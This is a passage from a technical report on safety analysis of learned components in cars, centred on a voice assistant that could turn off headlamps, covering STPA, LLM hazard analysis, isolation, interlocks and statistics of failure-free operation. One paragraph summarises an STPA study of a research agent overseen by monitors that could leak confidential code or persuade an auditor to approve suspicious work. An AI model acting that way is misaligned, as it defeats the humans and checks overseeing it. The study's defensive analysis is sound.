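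They found 47 failure modes with FMEA and 47 unsafe commands with STPA, without detailed knowledge of the model. With both methods, they found that a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only with STPA did they find problems in how teams worked together, such as the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements sending them too late for the developers to use. The harms were mostly social, not physical, but the finding about teams also applies to the car. The people who write the assistant's command list and those who update the lamp controller may work for different companies, and a late message between them could leave the headlamps unprotected.

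The researchers describe their analyses as illustrations. They checked the results against published discussions of image generators, but acknowledge that proper validation is hard because they were trying to predict failures that had not happened yet. In earlier interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies, Rismani and colleagues found that FMEA and STPA could give useful structure to the work but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

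Mylius applied STPA to the most capable general-purpose models. In his example, several people and automated monitors oversee a research agent that could leak confidential code. For one of 18 hazards, he traced four unsafe commands to their possible causes. Some causes were technical, such as a faulty memory reset. Others were human or organisational, such as the agent persuading an auditor to approve suspicious work, or managers delaying the agent's shutdown because a project is urgent. An earlier safety argument for the same example did not spell out some of these factors, though it was not meant to be exhaustive.

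He does not claim that only STPA could have found them. He expects its main advantage over unstructured approaches to be robustness, because it can identify causes they may miss, including interactions between people and software in which nothing has broken. It also leaves a record linking each loss to the commands and causes behind it, so the analysis is easier to update when the system changes. He cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the trial concerned the reliability of an online service and the judgement about prevented incidents was made in hindsight.

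### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model trained on a large amount of engineering text might identify some of the failures that people miss. Several groups have tried this, with mixed results. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report that language models can complete STPA tasks with high accuracy. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on an emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They found that it might be too unreliable to use without human intervention, but that it might outperform human experts in a carefully designed process. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out complete analyses by themselves and found weaknesses in both.

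The share of usable output from language models varies widely between studies. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), between 19% and 37% of the models' scenarios made sense. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites one study in which 64% of the models' responses contained useful information and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT suggested. These percentages are not directly comparable because the studies used different models and definitions of a good answer. In all of them, an engineer would have had to discard or repair a substantial share of the output.

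Nair and colleagues had two earlier expert analyses to build on, which had identified 68 and 290 failure modes in the radiotherapy software. They used four language models to suggest more. Of the 190 suggestions, they discarded 44 as irrelevant or meaningless and 67 as duplicates. The remaining 79, or 42%, were new. Most were minor, with an average risk priority number of 36, and only the three about unclear responsibility exceeded the high-risk threshold of 125. Two groups of users in South Africa agreed that these risks were plausible but thought their own procedures made them unlikely.

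Sorting through 190 suggestions was worthwhile because it turned up three important risks that two expert analyses had not clearly identified. The models were much less useful for ranking risks. They gave the 79 failure modes an average risk priority number of 110, about three times the experts' figure, mainly because they overestimated severity and how hard the problems would be to detect.

Missed hazards are harder to measure, because researchers need a list of what the model should have found. Nair and colleagues did not test how many of the experts' original failure modes the models would have missed. Wu and colleagues had better reference material, with 3,000 hazardous events that certified engineers had rated for car companies. All the events involved unintended acceleration or drive force, in different traffic, weather and road conditions.

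The models almost always identified who was at risk. They did far worse at describing how the danger developed in the given situation, with a best score of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, the engineers had described a car going downhill towards another vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a straight road and left out the slope and the distance, which both affect whether the driver can stop in time. Another language model assigned the scores, but its scores agreed closely with engineers' ratings of a sample of 180 answers.

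The models also had to choose classes for severity, exposure and controllability. Wu and colleagues measured the resulting ASILs with a score that combines how often a model is right when it assigns a level and what share of that level's cases it finds. The score weights rare and common levels equally, and a perfect score is 1. The best model scored 0.261. Simple hand-written rules, based on details such as the difference in speed between two vehicles, scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and instructions.

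The models had the most trouble rating controllability, as people often do. In one example, a car was slowing from 40 km/h with a pedestrian crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers chose C1, which gave ASIL B, but the model chose C3, which gave ASIL D. Overrating a hazard would waste effort, but underrating one could leave it unmanaged. Even with the better instructions, the models rated as QM 14.9% of the events that needed an ASIL, so an engineer who used them to screen components would wrongly exclude about one in seven of those events.

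The reference ratings are unproven expert opinions. Two reviewers agreed on about 90% of them, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Khastgir and colleagues saw much less agreement in their workshop, but the reviewers here may have agreed more easily because they were checking existing answers. The study covers only one kind of malfunction, so the models could do better or worse on headlamps.

### Using a model without narrowing the search

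Siddique argues that a model's suggestions can make engineers less thorough in several ways, and that these effects multiply. The model's list influences what they regard as a hazard, and checking it takes time they could have spent looking for other hazards. They may doubt a hazard they have found if the model did not mention it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

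An invented example shows why the order of work matters. Suppose engineers working alone find 60% of the hazards, a model finds 50%, and they find them independently. If they work separately and combine their lists, they miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the hazards and find 80%. Now suppose the engineers read the model's list first, and each of the four effects multiplies the share of hazards they find themselves by 0.8. That share falls to 0.6 × 0.8⁴, or about 25%, and the combined list covers about 62%, almost the same as the engineers would have found without the model. If each effect multiplied the share by 0.75 instead, the combined list would cover slightly less than the engineers would have found alone.

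The size of these effects is uncertain. Siddique estimates that engineers would spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking a model's output, but he did not measure this. He also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which help from AI reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Consultants are not safety engineers, but the result makes his concern credible. Having the engineers finish their own list before seeing the model's would take little extra effort. The radiotherapy study followed roughly this order, since the experts' analyses came years before the models' suggestions.

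### Can anyone prove that a list is complete?

Siddique's more basic objection is that nobody can verify, before a product goes into use, that an analysis by either a person or a model has identified every failure that could lead to harm. Some failures are discovered only through accidents, often years after the important design decisions, and companies tend to keep their accident records private. He adds that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system, so there is no single correct answer against which to check a list.

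Defenders of structured methods generally claim only that analysts can cover everything in a given description of the system. Tetteh and colleagues built this into their tool. For every command in the control structure, the software creates an empty entry for each of STPA's four types of unsafe command. The language model must fill each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip one. In tests with models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system.

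However, the language model also writes the control structure, and the software creates no entries for connections the model leaves out. The results also depend on the quality of the model. When the researchers had the tool analyse its own design, a pair of leading models recovered 18 of 21 principles for writing a sound analysis and all 8 principles for managing the tool safely. A weaker pair recovered 12 and 3 respectively with the same procedure.

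The objection therefore holds against any claim to have found every hazard, but it is a bigger problem for deciding that a component is not safety-relevant than for deciding that it is. Engineers can show that a component is safety-relevant by finding one believable path from its output to harm, but to show that it is not, they have to rule out every path. They can come close for a media player with a few fixed commands and no link to the rest of the car. They cannot for an assistant that writes free text and may soon gain new tools, so they should treat it as safety-relevant unless its makers restrict what it can reach.

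## Can a learned component be isolated so that its failures do not matter?

If engineers cannot list a component's failures, they can try to make those failures harmless by removing the paths through which they could hurt someone. A car's voice assistant might misunderstand any phrase in any accent, but its mistakes cannot leave the driver without headlamps if nothing it sends can turn them off.

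This idea follows the established order of preference in IEC 61508. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, repeats that order. Engineers should first make the design itself safe, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. For the assistant, the first choice would be to leave out the headlamp command, the second to add an interlock, and the last to print a warning in the owner's manual.

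### Freedom from interference

Suppose a car maker wants to run the assistant and the lamp controller's software on the same computer. AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership of car and software companies that publishes a common design for vehicle software, describes two options under ISO 26262. The maker can develop all the software to the highest integrity level that any part needs, or it can ensure freedom from interference, which means that faults in the lower-rated software cannot make the higher-rated software fail. The assistant is unlikely to meet ASIL B, so in practice the maker needs the second option.

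ISO 26262 groups interference into three types, according to *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021), a white paper from the software tool maker TASKING. The examples here apply these types to the assistant.

| Type | How the assistant could interfere | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | It overwrites the lamp controller's data | Hardware blocks writes outside the assistant's own area of memory |
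| Timing and execution | It occupies the processor, so the lamp software runs late or not at all | The operating system limits each program's running time, and a watchdog timer restarts the computer if a program stops reporting |
| Exchange of information | It floods the network, so a message to the lamp controller arrives late or never | The receiver checks that messages are complete, recent and in order |

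These protections have gaps. Memory protection works between separate areas, so two programs in the same area can still corrupt each other's data. On some chips, the protection hardware covers only one processor core. A timer that measures how long a program takes between two checkpoints does not detect a program that never reaches the second one. AUTOSAR also notes that the protective mechanisms are safety-related, so engineers must develop them with corresponding care.

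Even if this kind of protection worked perfectly, the assistant could still turn off the headlamps. If it sends a "headlamps off" message that is complete, on time and uncorrupted, the message passes every check and the lamp controller turns off the lamps, as its specification requires. Because this can happen without one element making another fail, engineers also have to decide what each sender's valid messages are allowed to do.

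### Looking for shared causes

Two parts can fail together even if neither affects the other, for example because both depend on the same power supply, sensor or processor. Engineers look for these shared causes in a dependent failure analysis, which also covers failures that spread from one part to another. The chip maker Analog Devices describes engineers examining every part of a design to see whether a QM element could make an ASIL-rated one fail, and calls the work resource-intensive.

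A rare fault that affects both a learned component and its safeguard can add more risk than their independent failures. Suppose the assistant wrongly sends "headlamps off" on one night drive in 1,000, and an interlock that should block the command fails on one in 100,000. If these events are independent, they coincide on one drive in 100 million. But if a processor fault causes both on one drive in a million, the lamps go out about 100 times as often. Making the assistant ten times more accurate would then hardly reduce the risk, because nearly all of it comes from the processor fault.

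AUTOSAR's *Safety Use Case Example* (2025) applies this reasoning to headlamps. The left and right lamps have independent circuits so that no single fault can put out both. However, the example leaves out failures of the battery and the lamps' power supply because it assumes the maker deals with them elsewhere, so an analyst examining a real car would have to confirm that the maker had.

### Usage levels in TR 5469

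The final draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), gives an example of how to classify AI by its relationship to a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, but without automated decisions, as in fault diagnosis |
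| B1 | A development tool only, but the function developed with it can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | A development tool only, with no automated decisions by the function |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it because of sufficient segregation and control of its behaviour |

A second scale classifies the technology by how fully existing safety standards can cover its development, from class I (fully) to class III (not at all).

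The difference between C and D matters most for a convenience feature. ISO/IEC's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. For level D, it suggests running the AI in a "sandbox", an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer.

By that definition, adding an interlock would probably put the voice assistant at level C. The interlock has to act each time the assistant sends a wrong command to turn off the headlamps, so a worse assistant triggers it more often. To reach level D, engineers would have to prevent the assistant from sending headlamp commands at all and from disturbing the lamp controller in any other way.

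It is easy to misjudge whether a learned component's failures matter. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes trained models that forecast how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels. Operators can use the forecast to act early, and a separate conventional system automatically stops the refuelling if the gas reaches a flammable concentration. Flehmig and colleagues classify the forecast as level D because the shutdown system does not use it.

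But the forecast is meant to make emergency shutdowns rarer, which closely matches ISO/IEC's example of level C. It could also mislead people, because its average error in predicted concentration was about 1.8 percentage points and hydrogen can burn in air at 4%. The error may be smaller at low concentrations, and operators also see an uncertainty estimate. The forecast and the shutdown system can use the same sensors, so one bad reading could affect both. The automatic shutdown still limits the damage from a poor forecast, so the design may be sound even if the component needs a stricter label.

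The scheme has a more basic weakness for deciding relevance, because it assumes that engineers have identified a safety function. If nobody has noticed that the headlamps need protecting, a team could conclude that the assistant affects no safety function and place it at level D.

### What TS 22440 changes

ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow TR 5469. The main planned change is to set requirements instead of giving guidance and examples. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, a notice of the original proposal, explains that existing general safety standards do not deal with AI comprehensively, which makes it hard for industries to adopt AI. The planned scope includes using AI to design and verify safety functions, and general considerations on security threats.

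The series is unfinished. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project for Part 1, which covers requirements, began in February 2025, and engineers are meant to use the document alongside existing safety standards. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development in October. The BSI and DIN notices do not announce any change to the usage levels, so for now an engineer who cites level C or D is relying on an example in a technical report.

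### An interlock for the headlamps

The simplest interlock for the example car would be a rule in the lamp controller that rejects "headlamps off" commands from the assistant while the car is moving in the dark. The rule would block the command whether the assistant sent it in response to "good night", after mishearing a request about the reading lamp, or after correctly understanding a request to turn off all the lights.

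The interlock then becomes the safety-relevant part and takes on the ASIL B requirement, as in the earlier HARA example. The assistant can stay at QM if it cannot disable or bypass the interlock. AUTOSAR also assumes ASIL B for a total loss of low beam, and considers an unlit, winding country road the most critical situation.

The interlock also needs reliable inputs. The lamp controller already receives the outside light level, but engineers would have to add the car's speed. If the speed signal sticks at zero on a dark road, the interlock will treat the car as parked and let the command through. It would also let the command through if the light sensor registered a bright cabin as daylight.

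Engineers can make missing information harmless by choosing a safe default. In AUTOSAR's headlight example, the safe state is "low beam activated". If the message giving the ignition key's position fails for 200 milliseconds, the controller turns the lamps on. It also treats a fault in the light switch as a request for light. The response must take no more than half a second. This approach works when a signal disappears or is obviously faulty, but a believable wrong value, such as a speed of zero, needs a check against another source.

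Another option is to use a rule that needs less information. Lynk & Co's update after its 2026 crash blocked the voice command for turning off the headlamps whenever the car was moving, which does not require a light sensor. Drivers can no longer turn off the headlamps by voice while driving in daylight, but that seems a minor loss.

The timing of the check also matters. The table compares an interlock that checks each command on arrival with one that keeps checking and turns the lamps back on if necessary.

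| Situation | Checks on arrival | Keeps checking |
|---|---|---|
| Driver says "good night" on a dark motorway | Headlamps stay on | Headlamps stay on |
| Driver turns off the headlamps in a lit car park, then joins a dark road | Headlamps stay off | Headlamps come back on |
| Speed signal sticks at zero on a dark road, and the assistant sends "headlamps off" | Headlamps go off | Headlamps go off |
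| Assistant turns on full beam towards oncoming traffic | Other drivers are dazzled | Other drivers are dazzled |

An engineer who had considered only commands given while driving would have built the first version and missed the car-park problem. Both versions protect only against darkness, so neither prevents dazzling. With an interlock, nobody has to predict what the assistant will misunderstand, but somebody still has to identify the hazard.

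### Forbidden and permitted commands

The interlock blocks one command and lets everything else through. Engineers could instead list what the assistant may do while the car is moving and block the rest.

Suppose the assistant has 20 commands, and an update adds five more, including a "cinema mode" that darkens the whole car. If the engineers blocked only "headlamps off" on the motorway, all five new commands will work there as soon as the update arrives. If they instead allowed only the other 19 original commands, each new command will stay blocked there until somebody approves it.

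Mistakes in a permitted list are also easier to discover. Drivers will complain if engineers forget to permit a harmless command, but if engineers forget to forbid a dangerous one, they may learn of it only after a crash. Some of the cars that owners tried after the Lynk & Co crash seemed to be missing a prohibition like this.

AUTOSAR's example permits only the light switch or the ignition to turn off the low beam, and while the ignition is on, the switch signal must be steady for 20 milliseconds. A voice assistant added later could not turn off the low beam unless engineers deliberately changed that rule.

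A list of permitted commands can still fail if a command changes meaning, as "lights off" did in the earlier example of a lamp controller update. Engineers can prevent this by listing the lamps each sender may control, rather than command names, and enforcing the list where the controller switches the power. Even then, a permitted change to the cabin lamps could affect the headlamps through the light sensor.

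Neither kind of list works well for free text, because engineers cannot list every sentence that might mislead a driver.

### The Jeep recall

In July 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States because attackers could use the entertainment system to interfere with driving. Security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had demonstrated this on a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. According to SecurityWeek, a remote attacker could do anything from taking over the entertainment system to shutting off the engine.

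The affected models had a connected entertainment system called Uconnect. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, reported that some of these systems apparently accepted connections over the Sprint mobile network. It said the vehicles' safety systems mitigated this type of attack but did not completely prevent it. In its *Important Safety Recall* notice to owners, FCA acknowledged that unauthorised access could distract the driver and cause a crash without warning.

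An analyst who considered only the entertainment unit's purpose and intended commands would have missed its path to the engine. Engineers therefore also have to test whether a compromised unit can reach equipment it was not meant to control.

*Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015) describes Fiat Chrysler's software update and cites a USA Today report that the company issued it under government pressure. *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004* records that NHTSA opened its own inquiry the day after the company decided on the recall. Meanwhile, the mobile carrier had blocked remote access to the open connection without anyone having to touch the cars.

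The carrier's block also protected vehicles that the company had not yet identified as affected. According to its chronology of the recall, FCA US confirmed only on 3 August that certain Jeep Renegades had the same problem, and the block already covered them by then. The Jeep case is therefore evidence that assumed separation can fail, and that closing a path can work before anyone has identified every system that needs the protection.

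The attack was deliberate and did not involve a learned component. FCA US knew of no unlawful attack on its vehicles in normal use. An accidental fault is much less likely than a determined attacker to produce the exact messages that stop an engine, so the case is weak evidence of how often accidents would happen this way. However, a voice assistant could make an attack easier, because an attacker might not need to break into the car if a recorded voice on the radio could trigger a command.

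### Paths that remain or reopen

Isolating an assistant from the car's other systems does not prevent it from affecting safety through the driver. An assistant connected only to the loudspeakers can still draw the driver's eyes from the road or give advice that the driver wrongly trusts. Engineers can reduce this risk by limiting when the assistant speaks and what it shows on the screen, but those limits also make it less useful.

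Separating components within the car is also becoming harder. Many older cars have a separate small computer for each group of functions, whereas newer designs often combine functions on a few powerful ones. Engineers of these newer designs have to replace physical separation with software barriers and protective hardware on shared chips. TASKING, which has a commercial interest in the problem, says current trends in vehicle hardware and software make interference more likely. The Lynk & Co Z20 had a centralised design, and the Internet Info Agency reports that the car initially did not adequately isolate permissions for safety-critical operations.

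Isolation is still possible in a centralised design. Texas Instruments describes a vehicle chip with a "safety island" that has its own voltage, clock and reset controls, and can keep running if the rest of the chip crashes. This protects the lamp software from a crash elsewhere, but it would not stop a valid command to turn off the lamps.

Later features can also reopen a path that engineers had closed. Suppose a car maker adds a workshop mode that bypasses the interlock so that a technician can switch off every lamp for testing. If another update lets the assistant open vehicle menus on request, the assistant may be able to start the workshop mode. Each team could consider its own change harmless. To catch this, the maker would have to repeat its tests on the complete car after every update, including those that seem unrelated to the headlamps.

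### The case for isolating anyway

Isolation has a strong advantage over trying to perfect the assistant, because engineers can test a small interlock much more thoroughly. With 20 commands, and speed and light signals that each have two valid values or are missing, there are 20 × 3 × 3 = 180 combinations, which an automated test could run after every update. Engineers would also need to test timing, sequences and plausible false signals, but that is still far less work than testing everything a driver might say. The interlock also stays the same when developers retrain the assistant.

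The cost is also easier to justify. LDRA, which sells software testing tools, describes how medical device makers separate their software to avoid developing all of it to the strictest level. The same approach would let a car maker concentrate its effort on a short piece of conventional code.

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three designs from a draft of TR 5469: a conventional backup, a supervisor that keeps the AI within safe limits, and several AI components whose outputs are combined or put to a vote. It offers the third for cases where neither a backup nor safe limits are available, and recommends varying the teams, training data, labelling rules and hardware so that the components do not make the same mistakes. The headlamps have an obvious safe limit, so an interlock is more suitable here, and simpler than building several assistants.

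Isolation can therefore justify an ordinary quality rating for the assistant, but the rating depends on the interlock. The engineers should record that dependence so that anyone who later changes the interlock, its signals or the assistant's connections knows to reassess the rating.

Isolation works best when the car can safely ignore the learned component. Nothing dangerous happens if the lamp controller rejects a voice command on a dark road. But a trained model that detects pedestrians for automatic braking has to influence the brakes to be useful. An interlock could limit unnecessary braking, but it could not make the model detect a pedestrian it had missed, so engineers would still need evidence that the model performs well enough.

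## How much trouble-free operation shows that a component is harmless?

Engineers who cannot isolate a learned component or list its failures may argue that it is harmless because it has run for years without hurting anyone. The strength of this argument depends on how many hours the component has run and whether anyone would have noticed a failure.

Suppose a car is driven for an hour a day for ten years, or 3,650 hours, and its voice assistant never wrongly turns off the headlamps. By a standard statistical rule, this record supports only the claim that such failures happen less than about once in 1,200 hours. If the assistants in 100,000 cars driven as much failed at that rate, they would wrongly turn off the headlamps in about 80 cars a day.

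### The rule of three

Suppose a component causes a harmful event with probability p in each trial, such as an hour of driving, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through one trial without an event is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound on p, statisticians look for the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

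(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this kind of confidence measures how severely the test challenges an unreliable system. It does not mean the component has a 95% probability of being safe.

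Suppose the car maker wants to show that the assistant wrongly turns off the headlamps less than once in 100 million hours, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. It needs 3 ÷ 10⁻⁸, or 300 million, hours of driving without this failure. If 100,000 cars are each driven for an hour a day, that takes 3,000 days, or just over eight years. If only 5% of the driving is on unlit roads at night, showing the same rate for those hours alone takes 60,000 days, or about 164 years.

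Few assistants stay the same for eight years. If the maker changes the assistant's behaviour every 30 days, each version accumulates only 3 million hours, enough to support a claim of at most one event per million hours, which is 100 times the target rate. The count need not restart after a change to an icon's colour, but it should after retraining, which can alter the response to any phrase.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Zhao and colleagues put the death rate for human drivers in the United States in 2013 at 1.09 per 100 million miles. A RAND study found that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match that rate. That distance is 3 divided by the human rate.

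### Failures nobody has seen yet

The rule of three treats all harmful events alike, but engineers also want to know whether their tests have revealed most of the ways a component can go wrong. The Good–Turing estimate, published by I. J. Good in 1953 and also credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next trial will show a new kind of failure:

Chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of trials

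Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain the formula by removing one trial from the record and treating it as if it had not happened yet. Its failure would be new only if that kind of failure appears exactly once in the full record. Repeating this for every trial gives the share of trials whose failures would have been new.

Suppose engineers log 40,000 trips and find 12 kinds of misunderstanding that each occurred once. The chance that the next trip shows a new kind is about 12 ÷ 40,000, or 1 in 3,300. If 100,000 owners then make one trip each, about 30 of those trips will show a kind the engineers have never seen. This calculation doesn't estimate how many of the new kinds will be dangerous. Most may be harmless, such as a new way of choosing the wrong song.

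The answer also depends on how engineers classify failures. If they treat every misheard phrase as a separate kind, they may find 12 kinds that occurred only once. If they group the same failures by which lamp went off, every kind may have occurred several times, which would reduce the estimate to zero.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same effect with wearable sensors that recognise physical activities. One public dataset had 14 categories when they sorted it by activity alone, and 78 when they added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. With a still finer division, they estimated that about 95% of real use would fall into categories with fewer than five examples. They got a similar figure from 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and concluded that the problem is general. But sorting 275 records into many categories will leave most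 categories with few examples, so the 95% probably reflects how finely they sorted the data as much as any danger in the models.

### When the assumptions fail

Both formulas assume that trials are independent, that conditions stay the same, and that people notice and record every failure. All three assumptions are doubtful for learned components.

Trials are not independent when every car runs the same trained model. If a popular radio advertisement contains a phrase that sounds like "headlamps off", thousands of cars could respond on the same evening after years without trouble. Repeating similar conditions can also make a test look more thorough than it was. Pananjady and colleagues analyse a sequence in which each trial usually repeats the one before. Suppose a test driver repeats each journey about 100 times before switching to another, chosen from an enormous range. Few journeys will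 appear only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the untried share will be below 1%, even though more than three-quarters of the possible journeys remain untried. Pananjady and colleagues reduce this error by leaving out a group of neighbouring trials, instead of a single trial, when they check whether a journey is new.

A failure-free record can become less convincing as it gets longer. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated the least confidence an assessor could justify after a run of failure-free decisions. If the assessor had some doubt that the decisions were independent, this minimum rose at first but eventually fell towards zero as the run continued. An unreliable system can go a very long time without failing if conditions stay easy, so a long run may be evidence of easy conditions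 rather than reliability. This is a worst-case result, and the fall comes later if the assessor has good reasons to believe the decisions are independent.

Operating conditions change even when the software does not. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) call reliability a "user-centred property" because it depends on how people use the software. An assistant with a clean record among commuters may behave differently in taxis, where passengers talk in the back at night.

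Unrecorded failures may be the most serious problem for a convenience feature. A driver who loses the headlamps for two seconds and restores them by hand will probably not report the failure. If the maker hears about only one failure in ten, it needs ten times as much operation without a report to support the same claim. Showing that the headlamps meet their target would then take 30,000 days instead of 3,000.

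Incomplete records can also mislead assessors by making a component look easier to trust again after a failure. Salako and Muhammad considered a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should continue or intervene. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. They asked how many further correct decisions would restore an assessor's confidence after one failure. In one example, an assessor who knew which type of failure had occurred needed about 10 trillion, roughly 1,000 times as many as an assessor who knew only that the monitor had failed.

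### The heavy-tail argument

The usual response to a new failure is to fix it and keep testing. Koopman's presentation on self-driving cars, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), explains why this may not be enough. It compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once in a million miles and differ only in how many kinds of surprise there are.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
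|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles of testing | All 100, about ten times each | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million miles |

Both cars produce about 1,000 surprises during testing. Developers of the first can fix nearly everything, while developers of the second gain almost nothing from a similar amount of testing. Statisticians say the second car has a heavy tail, because rare events make up a large part of the total.

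The row for kinds seen once shows how the Good–Turing estimate could distinguish the two cars. For the second car, the estimate is about 990 new kinds per billion miles, or one every 1.01 million miles, which matches the distance between surprises after all the repairs. Developers who keep finding new kinds should therefore doubt that their repairs are helping much.

Whether real driving has such a heavy tail is uncertain, and Koopman put a question mark after the phrase in his slides. His later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives a reason to expect one. Ordinary things can combine in unfamiliar ways. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car can continue once it is safe, but if a person is holding a portable stop sign, they may be a construction worker, and the car must wait until the sign is turned. A model trained on many examples of people, poles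 and stop signs could still get this wrong.

The argument also assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. Retraining might fix a whole family of related mistakes, or it might not fix the one that prompted it. The voice assistant may have a heavy tail of misunderstood phrases, but an interlock has to handle only 20 commands. A self-driving car has no comparably short list of dangerous situations.

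### Combining the record with other evidence

Engineers judge a component by its design and test results as well as its time on the road. Bayesian methods express that earlier evidence as a prior and combine it with operating data. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify that much detail. The details they invent can strongly affect the result when the operating data contain few or no failures.

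Conservative Bayesian methods need only a partly specified prior. In the main example from Zhao and colleagues, an assessor is 90% confident that a self-driving car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, measured by deaths per mile, but does not have to say how the remaining 10% of the probability is distributed. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit this statement.

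In this example, the least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability on a car that only just meets the target, and 10% on one that is very slightly worse than a human driver. The first car would have about a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and the second about a 47% chance. Multiplying each chance by its prior probability gives 0.89 and 0.047. The confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is therefore 0.89 ÷ (0.89 + 0.047), or 95%.

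| Evidence before road testing | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| None used (the RAND calculation) | 275 million |
| 90% confidence that the car meets the target | 69 million |
| 10% confidence that the car meets the target | 476 million |

Good earlier evidence cuts the required distance by three-quarters, while weak evidence increases it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% might come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For the voice assistant, that subsystem would be the interlock.

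The method requires many more miles after a failure. With the same 90% prior, showing a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles would take about 190 million miles with no deaths, but 3.88 billion miles with one.

It also gives a more precise account of how an update affects the count. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed, because the assessor had direct evidence that the old version met its target but has only a fairly weak belief that the new one is no worse.

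Moving an unchanged car to new conditions has a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a car that drives through a winter without failing and then continues into summer. In this example, an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous could count 1,000 winter driving scenarios as about 120 summer ones. Each additional winter scenario would add less than the one before.

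All of these results depend on the prior, and overconfident engineers can supply a bad one. For example, a prior based on AECL's unjustified estimate for the Therac-25's computer would have made a short record without failures look like strong evidence of safety. Conservative methods guard against invented detail in a prior, but they cannot correct a confident statement that is wrong.

They also don't answer the heavy-tail argument. They can help developers show that a rate is low when it is, but Koopman's second car had a high rate. Its developers could measure that rate accurately after a billion miles, and their difficulty was reducing it.

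### Monitoring that can overturn the first decision

A clean record puts an upper bound on how often a component causes harm but cannot rule harm out, whereas a single event can show that the component is able to cause it. Field data can therefore justify moving a component into a stricter class much more easily than moving it out of one.

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, builds this kind of correction into the safety case, the structured argument that a product is safe enough. It requires safety performance indicators, each of which compares a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case (*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, 2024). If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developers must investigate before relying on that claim again.

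A car maker could use the same idea for the voice assistant, even if it had rated the assistant QM. The thresholds here are illustrative.

| Measurement | Claim it tests | Review the rating if |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp controller blocks "headlamps off" from the assistant | The assistant rarely sends dangerous commands | It happens more than once in 100,000 night trips |
| A driver restores the headlamps by hand within ten seconds of a voice command | Voice commands cannot leave a driver without light | It happens once |
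| Drivers repeat the same request three times | The assistant does not distract drivers much | The rate doubles after an update |

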